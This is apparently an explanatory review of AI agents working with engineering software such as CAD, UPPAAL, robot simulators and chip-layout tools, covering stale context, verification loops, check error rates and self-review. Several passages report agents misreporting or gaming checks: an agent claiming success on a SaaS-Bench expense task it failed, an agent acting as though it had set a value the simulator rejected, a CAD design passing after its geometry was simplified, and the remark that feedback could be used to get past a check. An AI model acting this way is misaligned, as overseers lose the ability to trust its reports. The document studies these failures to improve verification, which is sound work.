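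An outside agent such as Claude Code has to call this tool itself. Dolog and colleagues point out that MCP has no standard way for a program to add a user's edits to the model's context, so an agent may miss those edits unless it checks for them. They also built a chat window into UPPAAL that can attach the user's selection to every message, but the developers have to maintain it, and its agent can't use the other tools that come with Claude Code.

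UPPAAL had no separate route for reads, so while it was checking a property or learning a control strategy, it blocked every other request, including requests to read the model. In one session, eight of the agent's 59 tool calls failed because the program was busy, and another timed out.

### A shared copy of a chip design

*OpenLayout* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several agents work together on the physical layout of a chip. The agents share a saved copy of the design, called the DesignContext, which records the chip's dimensions, the arrangement of the clock network, and the locations of macros (large ready-made blocks such as memories). The system fills in this copy by querying the layout program after setup, so the agents start with the same figures and don't each have to repeat the queries. They can also query the layout program directly.

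A saved copy of the design becomes stale if the design changes and the copy isn't updated. For example, one agent might move a memory block while another plans wires around its old location. The saved location was correct when the system recorded it, so the value itself doesn't look wrong. The agents can't find the error by checking with each other either, because they all use the same copy.

Undoing work can cause the same problem. To try several changes, OpenLayout saves the design, tests one change, and restores the saved version before testing the next. A location recorded during a trial would be wrong after the design was restored. The safest approach is to read the affected values again after every edit or restore. Another option is to save a revision number with the copied values and compare it with the program's current number before relying on them.

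Models may rely on stale data even when they have better evidence. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected mismatches from 38 live websites. For some, the researchers saved a page's underlying text, then took a screenshot after a clock, price or counter on the page had changed. When models received both and had to give the current value, they chose the outdated text in up to 88% of cases.

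Poor eyesight was not the main cause. In another test, Zhang and colleagues edited the text behind 120 items on web pages so that it conflicted with the screenshots. With only the screenshot, the models read 85% to 93% of the items correctly. The researchers then measured how often the models gave up a correct reading when they also saw the false text:

PFG = (items read correctly from the image but answered with the false text when given both) / (items read correctly from the image)

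The perception-fusion gap (PFG) was 0.51 for GPT-5.4 and ranged from 0.30 to 0.75 across the seven models. When a conflict between the two sources at the first step of a longer task gave the agent a false belief, the agent recovered in at most 3% of runs. Warnings in the prompt did not stop the wrong actions, but an automatic check that made the agent look again when the sources disagreed reduced them.

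The screen was always accurate in this study, but in other software it can lag behind the stored data, as it did with the bolt hole. The results are therefore better evidence that models rely on text too readily than that screenshots are more accurate than text.

### What the agent does not see

An agent may have to guess when the result of a query leaves something out. The chemical simulator doesn't expose the names of the ports where streams connect to a column, so the user had to supply them. When Liang and colleagues asked the agent to build a plant model from a short description, they had the user make the connections. The agent still suggested port names, which were close but not exact. A person could easily correct them, but another agent might have used them unchanged.

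The same agent also tried to set the flow of methanol leaving the column to 5 kg per second. The simulator calculates this value from other settings and doesn't accept it as an input, but the agent carried on as though it had set the flow. If the tool had marked which values the agent could change and returned an error when it tried to set any other, the agent could have corrected its mistake.

Sometimes the information an agent needs exists only in the running program. In one UPPAAL session, the agent had the program learn a strategy for controlling the water level in a pond. The program kept the strategy in working memory, not in the model file, and the user later found that it had disappeared. Reading the model file would not have revealed the problem. The agent then added commands to save and reload the strategy.

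A summary can also leave out the value that matters most. In OpenLayout, one agent condenses long logs into measurements such as timing, wiring and power, and the language model receives these instead of the raw logs. This saves tokens and keeps designs confidential. One measurement, worst negative slack, shows how far the slowest signal misses its deadline. A good figure could be misleading if the log also contained a warning that the program had skipped some signals. Letting the agent search the full log would reduce this risk but could expose confidential details to the model.

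Even an agent with all the relevant numbers may emphasize the wrong ones. In the methanol example, the agent called the separation excellent because the water leaving the column contained almost no methanol. But the methanol product was only 84.2% pure.

### Changes between reading and editing

A fresh reading can go out of date before the agent uses it. Suppose the agent reads the hole's position as 18.5 mm and adds 2 mm to get a target of 20.5 mm, but a colleague moves the hole to 19.0 mm in the meantime. The agent's edit then moves the hole by 1.5 mm instead of 2 mm and overwrites the colleague's change. Measuring the hole afterwards doesn't reveal the conflict, because the result is the 20.5 mm the agent expected.

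The revision number can prevent this. The agent sends the number from its reading, 412, with the edit, and the program rejects the edit if the project has since reached revision 413. The agent then reads the position again and calculates a new target. Some CLI-Anything wrappers lock a project's session file while saving it, so that two commands can't corrupt the file by writing at once. This lock wouldn't help here, because the colleague's change comes between the agent's reading and its edit.

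It also helps to tell the agent what other people have done. When the modeller types commands, the PFC bridge adds them to the agent's next tool result, so the agent doesn't see them until it calls a tool. During one calibration, the agent responded to such commands by adding a check to its script that would stop the run if someone replaced the model partway through.

In a UPPAAL teaching session, the agent changed a model to show a beginner what would break, then used `getContext` to check for the user's edits before restoring the original. UPPAAL's command for replacing a whole model also erases the undo history. In two other sessions, the agent saved a copy of the user's unsaved work before running that command.

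## How a verification loop works

A verification loop measures the result of each edit and has the model try again if the result is wrong. Without this check, an agent can't be sure that an edit did what it intended, even if it has read the right manual page and the current state of the project. In the bolt-hole example, the program accepted the new position without an error, but the hole didn't move.

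### The steps of the loop

Before the loop starts, someone has to set a target, a tolerance and a budget. For the bolt hole, these might be 20.5 mm from the edge, 0.05 mm either way, and five attempts. The loop then runs as follows:

1. Edit the project.
2. Run whatever makes the edit take effect, such as a rebuild or a simulation.
3. Measure the result.
4. Compare each measurement with its target. If all of them are within tolerance, stop and report success.
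5. If the budget has run out, stop and report which checks still fail.
6. Otherwise, give the model the measurements, have it revise the edit, and go back to step 1.

The bolt hole was 2 mm short on the first attempt and passed on the second, with three attempts to spare.

A tolerance can be too tight or too loose. Rounding inside the program might make a correct hole measure 20.4999 mm, which a tolerance of zero would reject. A tolerance of 3 mm would accept the hole that never moved.

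Most jobs need several checks, and one version of the work has to pass them all. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, write this as a product:

*J*(*y*) = *c*₁(*y*) × *c*₂(*y*) × … × *c*ₙ(*y*)

Each *c* is 1 if version *y* passes that check and 0 if it fails, so a single failure makes *J* zero. Fixing one property can break another, so the loop must repeat every check after each revision.

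When the budget runs out, the agent should hand over its last version marked as unfinished, with a list of the failures. Otherwise the user may take it for a success.

A measurement can show that a result is wrong without showing what to change. An agent can find out by changing one setting, keeping the rest fixed, and comparing the new result with the old one. *LLM Agents Perform Controlled Experiments Using Simulation Models* (Xia, Weyrich and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that did this with a simulator of drug crystallization. One user wanted crystals with a median size of 50 micrometres. A model without the simulator suggested slowing the cooling from 5.25 °C an hour to about 3 °C an hour. This advice was backwards, because the faster rate gave larger crystals in the simulator. The agents with the simulator recommended cooling faster than 5.25 °C an hour, but they did not name a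 rate that produced 50 micrometres.

Across five tasks, 76% of the changes that the agents expected to help did help in the simulator. The agents ran on GPT-4o, and newer models may guess better. Changing one setting at a time can miss settings that help only in combination. Xia and colleagues point out that a simulated result is useful only to the extent that the simulator matches the real process.

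### What each kind of check can detect

The table lists five kinds of check, with an example of each for the bolt hole and an error that it could miss.

| Check | Example | Error it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | The command follows the program's grammar | The argument is a position, and the agent gave a shift |
| Execution | The program runs the command without an error | The hole stays put until a rebuild |
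| Existence and format | The saved part file exists and opens | The file contains the old shape |
| Measured properties | The hole is 20.5 mm from the edge | The hole no longer lines up with the second part |
| Fitness for purpose | The bracket bolts on and carries its load | The load in service is higher than the load in the test |

Running the checks in this order makes sense because syntax checks are quick and a part can't be measured if its file won't open. But passing the quick checks is weak evidence that the output will pass the others. The outdated test command in the study of instruction files usually reported success although it ran no tests, so a check of the exit code alone would have accepted it.

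Fitness for purpose is the hardest property to check automatically because users rarely write down everything they need. Engineers can check parts of it with calculations, such as finite-element and design-rule checks, but a person has to judge the rest.

### Testing a plan before acting

Some checks can run before the agent changes anything. *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (Jobs, Vieira da Silva and colleagues, 2025) describes one for Blocksworld, a simulation in which a robot gripper rearranges stacks of blocks. The gripper can hold one block at a time and lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. The table has room for a limited number of stacks.

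The agent sends its whole sequence of moves to a tool called `verify_plan`. The tool checks each move against the rules and the state the blocks would be in by then, without moving the actual blocks. If a move breaks a rule, the tool returns the first such move and explains the problem.

Suppose block A sits on block B, and the agent's plan starts by picking up B. The tool would reject this move because A is in the way. The agent could then add moves to put A on the table first and resubmit the plan. A syntax check would miss this error, since picking up B is a valid command and fails here only because A is on top of it.

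The agent's prompt listed seven steps: read the rules, read the current state, make a plan, verify it, correct it if necessary, carry it out, and confirm that the blocks match the goal. The last step matters because `verify_plan` checks only that the moves are allowed, so a plan can pass and still leave the blocks in the wrong order.

Jobs and colleagues tested an agent running OpenAI's o3 on 50 problems, ten of each of five kinds. It solved 80% of the basic problems, with an average of 1.1 planning attempts. When it could see only the top two blocks of each stack, it solved 60% and averaged 3.1 attempts. It also recognised all ten impossible problems, though it sometimes called a solvable problem impossible. With ten problems of each kind and one run per problem, the gap between 80% and 60% is only two problems. Jobs and colleagues didn't test the agent without `verify_plan`, so the results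 don't show how much the tool helped. Verifying a plan before acting is most worthwhile when a wrong move would be damaging or impossible to undo.

### Robot programs that fail only when they run

Blocksworld has a few simple rules, so a tool can check a plan against all of them. An industrial robot has many more constraints, and the closest equivalent is to run its program in a simulator. Zhou, Chen and colleagues, whose agent looked up RAPID instructions before writing code, also connected the agent to RobotStudio, ABB's robot simulator.

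Each program's text first went through two checks. A structural check looked for unbalanced delimiters and unfilled placeholders, and a semantic check looked for the objects, tools, signals and motions that the user had asked for. The program then ran on a virtual controller in a model of the factory cell. Afterwards the agent could read the controller's error log, the robot's joint angles, the state of its signals, and the size and position of every object.

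In one task, a suction tool moved boxes from a conveyor to a pallet. The program used a release height of +40 mm, which left the tool 40 mm above the top of an orange box 100 mm tall. It used the same setting for a green box 200 mm tall. The tool was therefore inside the green box, 60 mm below its top, when the suction turned off, and the box did not come free. Adding the 100 mm difference in height gave the correct setting, +140 mm.

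Both text checks missed this fault because the instructions were valid and the semantic check did not model the shape of the box around the suction tool. The robot's motions were also possible. The agent caught the fault by checking the box's movement. It accepted a placement only if the box had stopped moving with the tool and stayed near its planned position on the pallet. Checking the suction signal alone would have missed the fault, because the program had switched the suction off as intended.

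In two more tasks, the robot had to build a three-layer pyramid from 14 boxes. For the orange boxes, the agent read the existing coordinate frames from the controller and the box dimensions from the scene, then calculated the height of each layer. The robot built the pyramid on the first attempt.

The green boxes were taller and went on a different pallet. The agent again read their dimensions and recalculated the heights, but the first two attempts failed because some positions were out of the robot's reach. The program's text contained no errors, but whether the arm can reach a point depends on where the pallet stands and how the arm is built, so the fault appeared only when the virtual controller ran the program.

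After a change to the target positions and the approach height, the robot placed six boxes and stopped. The controller reported that the fifth axis, a wrist joint, was out of range. Joint readings showed that the program's stored home pose put this axis at about 111.7 degrees. The program returned to that pose with `MoveAbsJ`, which sends every joint to a stated angle. The corrected version used `MoveAbsJ` to reach a different pose, with the fifth axis near zero. It then returned home with `MoveJ`, which let the controller choose safer joint angles, and the robot placed all 14 boxes.

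The text checks could not have found this fault either, because it depended on the angles the joints reached over repeated cycles. A simulation of one box would also have missed it, since the first six went well. A test run therefore has to be long enough for such errors to build up.

These three tasks show how execution can expose a fault, but they are too few to give a success rate. The loop also relied on Zhou, Chen and colleagues to prepare the simulated cell in advance, and on a person to start each task, choose when to run a correction and confirm the final result.

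### What a passed check is worth

A check can make two kinds of mistake. A false acceptance passes a wrong result, and a false rejection fails a right one. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt is right, *a* the share of wrong results that the check accepts, and *b* the share of right results that it rejects. The share of accepted results that are right is then:

*p*(1 − *b*) / [*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*]

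The fraction divides the right results that pass by all the results that pass. With 1,000 attempts, *p* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.05, the check accepts 285 of the 300 right results. If *a* is 0.2, it also accepts 140 of the 700 wrong results, so 285 of the 425 accepted results are right, or 67%. If *a* is 0.02, it accepts only 14 wrong results, and the share rises to 285 of 299, or 95%.

False rejections affect this share much less. If *b* were 0.5 instead of 0.05, with *a* still at 0.02, about 91% of accepted results would be right, but the agent would need more attempts to get a result accepted.

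The share of accepted results that are right also depends on how hard the job is. With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.05, it is about 98% on an easy job where *p* is 0.9, but only 35% on a hard one where *p* is 0.1. A check that has worked well on routine edits may therefore be inadequate for hard ones, even if its error rates are the same.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) subtract *p* from this share and call the result verifier gain. At *p* = 0.3, the two checks above have gains of 37 and 65 percentage points. A check that accepts right and wrong results at the same rate has a gain of zero, however strict it is.

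### Retrying without feedback

Suppose the agent starts again after each rejection, with the same chance of success every time. The chance that the check accepts any one attempt is *q* = *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*. With up to *n* attempts, the chance that the check accepts one of them is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which grows with *n*. But the chance that an accepted result is right is still *p*(1 − *b*) / *q*, however many attempts it took, because earlier rejections have no effect on a fresh attempt.

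The table shows what happens with *p* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.05.

| *a* | Attempts allowed | Accepts a right result (%) | Accepts a wrong result (%) | Accepts nothing (%) | Accepted results that are right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 28.5 | 14.0 | 57.5 | 67 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 62.8 | 30.9 | 6.3 | 67 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 28.5 | 1.4 | 70.1 | 95 |
| 0.02 | 5 | 79.2 | 3.9 | 16.9 | 95 |

With the weaker check, the chance of a right result and the chance of a wrong one both more than double when the agent is allowed five attempts. The better check also produces more right results in five attempts, because it less often ends the loop by accepting a wrong answer before the agent can reach a right one.

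In practice, the share of accepted results that are right can fall as the agent retries, because jobs differ in difficulty. Suppose half the jobs have *p* = 0.55 and half have *p* = 0.05, which still averages 0.3. With *a* = 0.2, 67% of the results accepted on the first attempt are right. Most of the easy jobs pass early, so later attempts are mainly on hard jobs, where most accepted results are wrong. Allowing five attempts lowers the overall share to 57%.

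Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in programming tasks. They accepted a program if it passed a basic set of tests, then used a much larger set to see whether it was right. The share of accepted programs that were wrong grew with the number of attempts. They also found that if accepting a wrong program does four times as much harm as accepting a right one does good, the best limit is five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined. At that ratio, accepting results is worthwhile only if more than 80% of them are right, so the agent with the 67% check would do better to deliver nothing.

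The models in that study are old, but the calculation applies to any model. If 67% of a weak model's accepted results are right, and a stronger model gets 75% right on its first try, no number of retries will bring the weak model's accuracy up to 75%.

### Retrying with feedback

A loop that reports what went wrong can do better than independent retries because it can raise *p*, the chance that an attempt is right. If feedback from a measurement raises *p* on the second attempt from 0.3 to 0.6, the share of accepted results that are right on that attempt rises from 67% to 88%, with *a*, the chance that the check accepts a wrong result, still at 0.2. This assumes the model uses the feedback to correct its work. It could also use the feedback to find a way past the check, which would raise *a*.

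The level of detail in the feedback can greatly affect how many problems a model solves. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 100 Blocksworld problems with an external checker that made no mistakes. The model solved 40% on its first try. With up to 15 rounds, it solved 60% when the checker reported only that a plan was wrong, 87% when the checker also named the first error, as `verify_plan` does, and 83% when it listed every error. Asking the original question up to 15 times without any feedback gave 68%, so reporting only that a plan was wrong was no better than retrying from scratch. On graph colouring, where the model had to give connected points different colours, no kind of feedback beat retrying without it.

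Newer models can do much more with exact feedback. Jiang, Liu and colleagues asked 19 models to write short texts that met strict requirements, such as an exact word count or a fixed set of words. After each draft, a program listed every remaining fault, and the model could revise up to eight times. Average success ranged from 17.4% for a very small model to 99.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of this range comes from differences in how well the models revise, as well as in how well they write a first draft. When pairs of small models revised the same first drafts, their success rates still differed by 42 to 77 percentage points.

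Failed runs often got stuck, and 79% to 90% of them, depending on the kind of requirement, exactly repeated an earlier draft. Among the harder exact-length runs, those with more repeats by the fourth revision were much less likely to succeed later. A harness could watch for repeats and, when it finds them, stop the run or ask for help. Deleting the earlier conversation is less reliable. It made one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, 42 points more likely to produce something new on its next try, but raised its final success rate by only 11 points, to 21.7%.

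Word-count feedback is unusually easy to act on because it gives the exact correction. When a controller reports that a wrist joint is out of range, the model still has to work out which move to change. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) finds a much lower repair rate on general command-line tasks. The ten agents tested almost always checked their work after reaching a complete solution. When a check correctly exposed an error, the agents fixed it 49% of the time on average, with a range from 24% to 76%. The checks missed many other errors.

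### When the model reviews its own work

Asking the model whether its work is right takes little compute and no extra tools, but it adds no new information about the project. In the bolt-hole example, the model could reread its command, confirm that 18.5 plus 2 is 20.5, and approve the edit even though the hole hadn't moved. If the model measured the hole, it would get the hole's actual position, which was not already in its context window.

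Self-review can even make correct work worse. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to school maths problems, and its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. When the researchers used the correct answers to decide when to stop, accuracy rose to 97.5%, because the model could no longer change an answer that was already right. Earlier studies had reported gains from self-correction using this kind of help, which an agent wouldn't have in real work.

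Stechly and colleagues measured both error rates when GPT-4 judged solutions itself. In graph colouring, it accepted 25 of 382 wrong solutions but rejected 113 of 118 right ones. With these figures, the formula gives a solution that GPT-4 approved an 11% chance of being right, compared with 16% for its unchecked first tries. In the full loop, self-review cut its success rate from 16% to 2%. In Blocksworld, where its judgements were better, self-review raised success from 40% to 55%, compared with 87% with the outside checker.

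A model tends to accept errors like its own. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models and found that models gained least from checking their own solutions and most from a check by a model from another family. Checkers were more likely to accept a wrong solution the more it resembled their own. Strong reasoning models also gained less from a separate review because they already check their work as they go. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 family. A model from another family is therefore a better reviewer than the original model, but it still can't tell whether the hole has moved without a measurement.

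More recent results are more favorable to self-review. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on logic, reasoning, exam questions and word games, and found an average improvement on every test. The largest gains came on SAT problems, in which the model has to set variables to true or false so that a logical formula holds. A solution can be hard to find, but the model can check it just by going through the formula. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%. At most 2.1% of answers to the SAT problems changed from right to wrong, compared with up to 13.25% on the reasoning and exam questions, where checking is harder.

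This suggests using self-review in domain software to catch errors that are visible in the text the model has. A model can notice a missing tool by comparing a robot program with the user's request, but it can't tell from the program whether a box has come free of the suction cup.

An agent has to check its work against the requirements even when it can see them. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* includes a task with five written requirements for a web page, among them an email field and 40 to 80 words of text. In this 2026 experiment, the agent accepted every change as progress, including changes that didn't help meet the requirements. A separate model acting as judge made no such mistakes on this task, but it often did on another task where it couldn't see the measure of success. In the formula, a reviewer that accepts everything has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, so the share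 of accepted results that are right is *p*.

An agent can also lose track of an error it has already found. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of office work in web applications, describes a 210-step run in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to process an expense claim. At step 124, the model noticed that a bill was dated 19 March instead of 20 March and planned to correct it. It later claimed success, but the task failed the benchmark's check. Rereading the bill at the end would have shown whether the date was right, without relying on the agent's account.

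## Checks in mechanical and chip design

Mechanical and chip engineers already have programs that check a design against written limits. An agent that can run these programs and use the results to improve the design doesn't have to rely on its own opinion of its work.

### Testing a part under load

Finite-element analysis (FEA) divides a part into a mesh of small pieces and calculates how each piece responds to the forces on it. The combined result gives the stresses in the part, how far it bends, the frequencies at which it vibrates, and the load at which it buckles.

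In *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback*, Son, Park and colleagues (2026) added FEA to an agent's loop. The agent reads a written brief and writes a program in CadQuery, a Python library for building 3D shapes. The program exports the finished part or assembly as a STEP file, a standard format for exchanging CAD models. The agent also labels the surfaces that hold the part in place and those that take the load, so the analysis can apply the forces correctly.

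Before submitting, the agent may use two tools. One guides it in writing a blueprint, a text file that sets out dimensions, materials, load paths and the surfaces where parts meet. The other renders the assembly from 21 viewpoints, including six close-ups and three see-through views of the inside. After the agent submits, a separate program runs the analysis in CalculiX, a free FEA package, and returns a short report of the requirements the design did not meet. The agent then revises its design and submits again.

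The test set has 50 briefs, 20 for single parts and 30 for assemblies, based on sources such as patents, supplier datasheets, engineering standards and student competitions. One brief asks for the frame of a single-seat off-road vehicle, built from steel tube 25.4 mm across. The stress in the tubes must stay below 246.7 megapascals, the frame must not move more than 25 mm at the driver's helmet, and it must withstand 1.5 times the rollover load without buckling. Earlier CAD tests mostly compared the agent's shape with a single reference model. Such a test would give a lower score to a frame with a different shape that was just as strong, and might give a high score to one whose bolt holes were a millimetre out of place.

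Son and colleagues tested four models at two levels of reasoning effort, at first without the optional tools. None of the 400 first attempts met every requirement in its brief, and only one of the 400 designs revised after a single FEA report did. The average share of requirements met rose by 13.4 percentage points. The largest gain was GPT-5.5's on assemblies, from 8.3% to 39.2%. The largest drop was Claude Opus 4.7's on single parts, where it had made the best first attempts, from 32.7% to 31.4%. Part of the average gain may come from having a second try, because every agent that got one also got a report.

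Of the two optional tools, the images helped the GPT models meet more requirements than the blueprint did. The images raised GPT-5.5's share of requirements met from 19.4% to 29.3%. Averaged over GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, the images added 6.3 points and the blueprint 0.3, though the blueprint added 3.9 points for the Claude models. The blueprint also helped GPT-5.5 match a reference shape, raising its score on household objects such as storage benches from 0.444 to 0.592. A score of 1 means that the boxes enclosing the two shapes coincide exactly. On the same objects, increasing the number of views from seven to 21 did not improve GPT-5.5's score, which was 0.583 with seven and 0.581 with 21.

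In the longest run, GPT-5.5 could submit up to ten times and use both tools. It met 60.5% of the requirements, compared with 38.8% after two attempts with FEA reports alone, and nine of the 50 designs passed completely. The average time per brief rose from about 10 minutes to 68. GPT-5.5 first received images at the second attempt, and after the sixth the FEA report gave the size of each failure and the surface or load involved. The score jumped after each of these changes. This fits the Blocksworld result, where naming the first error helped GPT-4 more than reporting only that its plan was wrong. But the changes came in the same order for every brief, so the extra attempts could explain part of each jump.

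Some of the nine designs passed because the agent improved the structure. It replaced a steel column that was too slender with a braced box column with four uprights. A spacecraft panel was already strong enough but weighed about 70 kg per square metre, more than ten times the limit. The agent kept the panel's outline but changed its construction, which reduced this to 4.2 kg. According to Son and colleagues, five of the nine repairs would not be visible in a rendered image, and the other four only partly visible.

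Three of the nine designs had failed mainly because their files did not list values such as the mass under the names the checker looked for. They already satisfied most of the physical requirements, so these were largely false rejections, and fixing the labels raised the score without making the designs much better. Another design, a launcher for a robot competition, passed after the agent replaced its detailed geometry with a simpler body that was easier to analyse. Checks on stress and displacement cannot show whether the simpler body would still work as a launcher.

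### Construction records and rendered images

A rendered image leaves out much of the information in a CAD model. *CADIR* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes a modelling system for agents that records every step in building a part as a graph. Each node stores one operation, such as cutting a hole, with its settings and links to the later operations that use the result. An agent can read a hole's exact diameter from the graph and see which features depend on the hole.

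The record also helps the agent refer to the right piece of the part. To round off an edge, the agent has to specify which one, but edge numbers, like positions in a list of holes, can change after an edit. In CADIR, the agent instead describes the edges it wants and can state how many it expects. Suppose it asks for the circular edges on top of a plate and expects four. If an earlier edit removed one of the holes, CADIR finds three edges and returns an error before the agent rounds anything. An image would also show three holes, but the agent would have to notice that one was missing.

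The same problem arises when a user moves the model to another program, such as FreeCAD, SolidWorks or Fusion 360, because each program numbers edges in its own way. CADIR compares the original edge with every candidate in the new program and calculates a difference score:

*D* = Σ *w* × *E*

Each *E* is the difference in one property, such as the type of curve, the length or the position of the centre, and *w* is the weight of that property. If no single candidate matches almost exactly, CADIR accepts the closest one only if its score is low enough and clearly better than the second-best. If the match is still ambiguous, CADIR reports a failure. Liu, Ni and colleagues tested this with 294 edits to models they had rebuilt in the three programs. Between 92% and 100% of the edits succeeded, depending on the program, compared with 62% to 71% when they matched edges by number.

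A program can run without error and still describe the wrong part. When GPT-5.4 wrote the programs, all 200 in CADIR ran without error, compared with 91.5% of those in CadQuery. But the average overlap with the intended shape was only 0.27 for CADIR and 0.23 for CadQuery, where 1 is a perfect match. Overlap is the volume the two shapes share divided by the total volume they cover together.

CADIR's score rose to 0.31 when the agent could also retrieve earlier models. Two systems that judge their work from rendered images, CADCodeVerify and CADDesigner, each scored 0.23. CADIR also uses a different modelling language and has its own agent that inspects the result visually, so these scores don't directly compare checking records with checking images. The record is better for checking dimensions, counts and collisions between parts in an assembly, while an image can reveal a mistake that nobody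 wrote a check for, such as a handle on the wrong side. Neither shows whether the part is strong enough, and Liu, Ni and colleagues leave simulation to future work.

### Repairing a chip layout

Chip designers depend on several automatic checks. Design-rule checking compares the shapes in a layout with the factory's limits, such as the smallest allowed gap between two wires. Timing analysis adds up the delays along each signal's path to see whether the signal meets its deadline. Equivalence checking tests whether two versions of a circuit always give the same outputs for the same inputs.

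In *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025), a survey of electronic design automation, Zang, Song and colleagues argue that such checks make it reasonable to use a model that sometimes guesses. The model only proposes a design, and a program with fixed rules accepts or rejects it. The argument holds only for faults the program can detect.

OpenLayout, whose agents share a saved copy of the chip design, arranges the large blocks, adds the power lines, places the small logic cells, builds the clock network and then routes the wires. After each stage, a debugging agent opens a skill that lists the checks for that stage and ways to fix common faults. It runs the checks, applies a fix and reruns the checks. It can retry twice for errors in a command's syntax, four times by changing the settings, and twice by going back to an earlier stage.

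If that budget runs out, another agent tries several sets of settings. It scores each trial as a weighted sum:

score = Σ *w* × *v*

Each *v* is a measurement scaled from 0 to 1, and *w* is its importance at that stage. The best trial becomes the starting point for the next batch. A weighted sum is useful for choosing what to try next, but a gain in one measurement can offset a failure in another. OpenLayout therefore has a separate test for success, such as no rule violations after routing. It also stops if the score is no longer improving or the budget runs out.

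The agents base these decisions on the measurements condensed from the log. For the AES-256 encryption circuit, the figures after routing included 0.12 nanoseconds of slack (the time to spare on the slowest path) and 303 rule violations. An agent can tell from these numbers that the timing is fine but the wiring needs work.

Li, Tang and colleagues first tested OpenLayout on short tasks, such as writing the commands to set a timing margin. In one commercial layout program, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 18.9% of the tasks right on the first try on its own, 60.0% with passages retrieved from manuals and guidebooks, and 80.0% in OpenLayout. On questions about timing analysis, it got 63.6% in all three conditions. The comparison may favour OpenLayout because its skills contain engineers' reference scripts and the tasks also come from scripts for real chips.

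They then had OpenLayout lay out ten complete designs. In the end, six met their timing requirements and had no rule violations. The table shows the slack and the number of rule violations at each point for five of the ten. Negative slack means that a signal arrives late.

| Design | Cells | Before routing | After routing | After final repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES-256 encryption | 15,516 | 0.006 ns, 0 | 0.120 ns, 303 | 0.119 ns, 0 |
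| Ethernet controller | 35,172 | 5.470 ns, 0 | 5.530 ns, 69 | 5.530 ns, 0 |
| Serial-port controller | 368 | 1.590 ns, 0 | −0.445 ns, 0 | −0.090 ns, 0 |
| Open910 processor | 754,981 | 0.001 ns, 0 | −0.431 ns, 127 | 0.008 ns, 125 |
| Large AI accelerator | 1,478,865 | −0.063 ns, 0 | 0.021 ns, 242 | 0.021 ns, 85 |

The repairs worked well on most of the smaller designs, but the three largest still had between 19 and 125 violations. Li, Tang and colleagues explain that fixing some violations requires work in the graphical interface, which a script can't easily do. The six successful designs are not ready to manufacture either, because OpenLayout does not yet check that the wiring in the layout matches the intended circuit.

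When the model had only retrieved documents to work from, all ten designs had a faulty power network by the third stage. OpenLayout had no violations at that stage in any design. The skills and the repair cycle could both have contributed, but Li, Tang and colleagues did not test them separately.

### When the next stage rejects a passed design

AES-256 had no rule violations before routing and 303 afterwards. The earlier check could not measure wires that did not exist yet. The serial-port controller met its timing target with 1.59 ns to spare before routing and missed it by 0.445 ns afterwards.

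Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) review 115 chip-design systems in *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* and describe each transfer between stages as a handoff. The next tool needs files that are in the right format, preserve the meaning of the design, and match that tool's settings and versions. The tool that produced the files may have checked only some of these requirements.

An agent might simplify a netlist, the list of a circuit's components and their connections, to save space. The smaller netlist passes the agent's area check, but if the agent has accidentally changed what the circuit does, an equivalence check will fail and the layout stage should reject the netlist. Even a correct netlist can cause problems if the timing limits file is out of date or the cell library is the wrong version.

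An early check may also test for less than the next stage needs. MEIC, a system for repairing circuit descriptions, reached a 93% pass rate on syntax but fixed the circuit's behaviour in only 78% of cases. Of the 63 systems that start from a written description, 52 report check results, but only two report using a separate reference, such as an existing test or a trusted model of the circuit.

Liu, Han and colleagues recommend recording each file's version, the tool settings and the files it depends on. If an engineer changes the timing limits, the system can find the later results that relied on the old limits and repeat those checks.

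### Compilers and simulators for Verilog

Before laying out a circuit, engineers describe what it should do in a language such as Verilog. A compiler checks that the description is valid, and a simulator runs it on test inputs. In *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation*, Yubeaton, Garg and Hegde (2026) tested what these tools add by giving each model the same tasks in two ways. In one, the model received all the files at once and gave a single answer. In the other, an agent had to find the files, edit them through the shell, and decide when to compile and simulate.

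| Model | Single answer (% correct) | Agent with tools (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.7 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 42.0 | 45.7 |
| MiniMax | 23.9 | 23.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.4 | 42.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 34.1 | 21.7 |

Two models did better as agents, two did clearly worse, and MiniMax hardly changed. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of the compiler and simulator, because the agents also had to find the files and edit them correctly. Kimi K2.5 crashed in 39% of its agent runs. In one Gemini run, the simulator printed hundreds of lines, which pushed the conversation past the model's limit of about a million tokens and ended the run. A summary like OpenLayout's could have prevented this.

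Yubeaton and colleagues then wrote a stricter prompt that required the agent to read every file, plan and make its changes, run the checks, and submit only after the code compiled. Gemini 3.1 Pro's crash rate fell from 9.1% to 1.7%, and its score recovered to 47.6%, about the same as its single-answer score. Kimi K2.5 improved to 25.0%, still well below its single-answer score. Adding two more checking programs changed the scores of the four models they tested by about two points or less.

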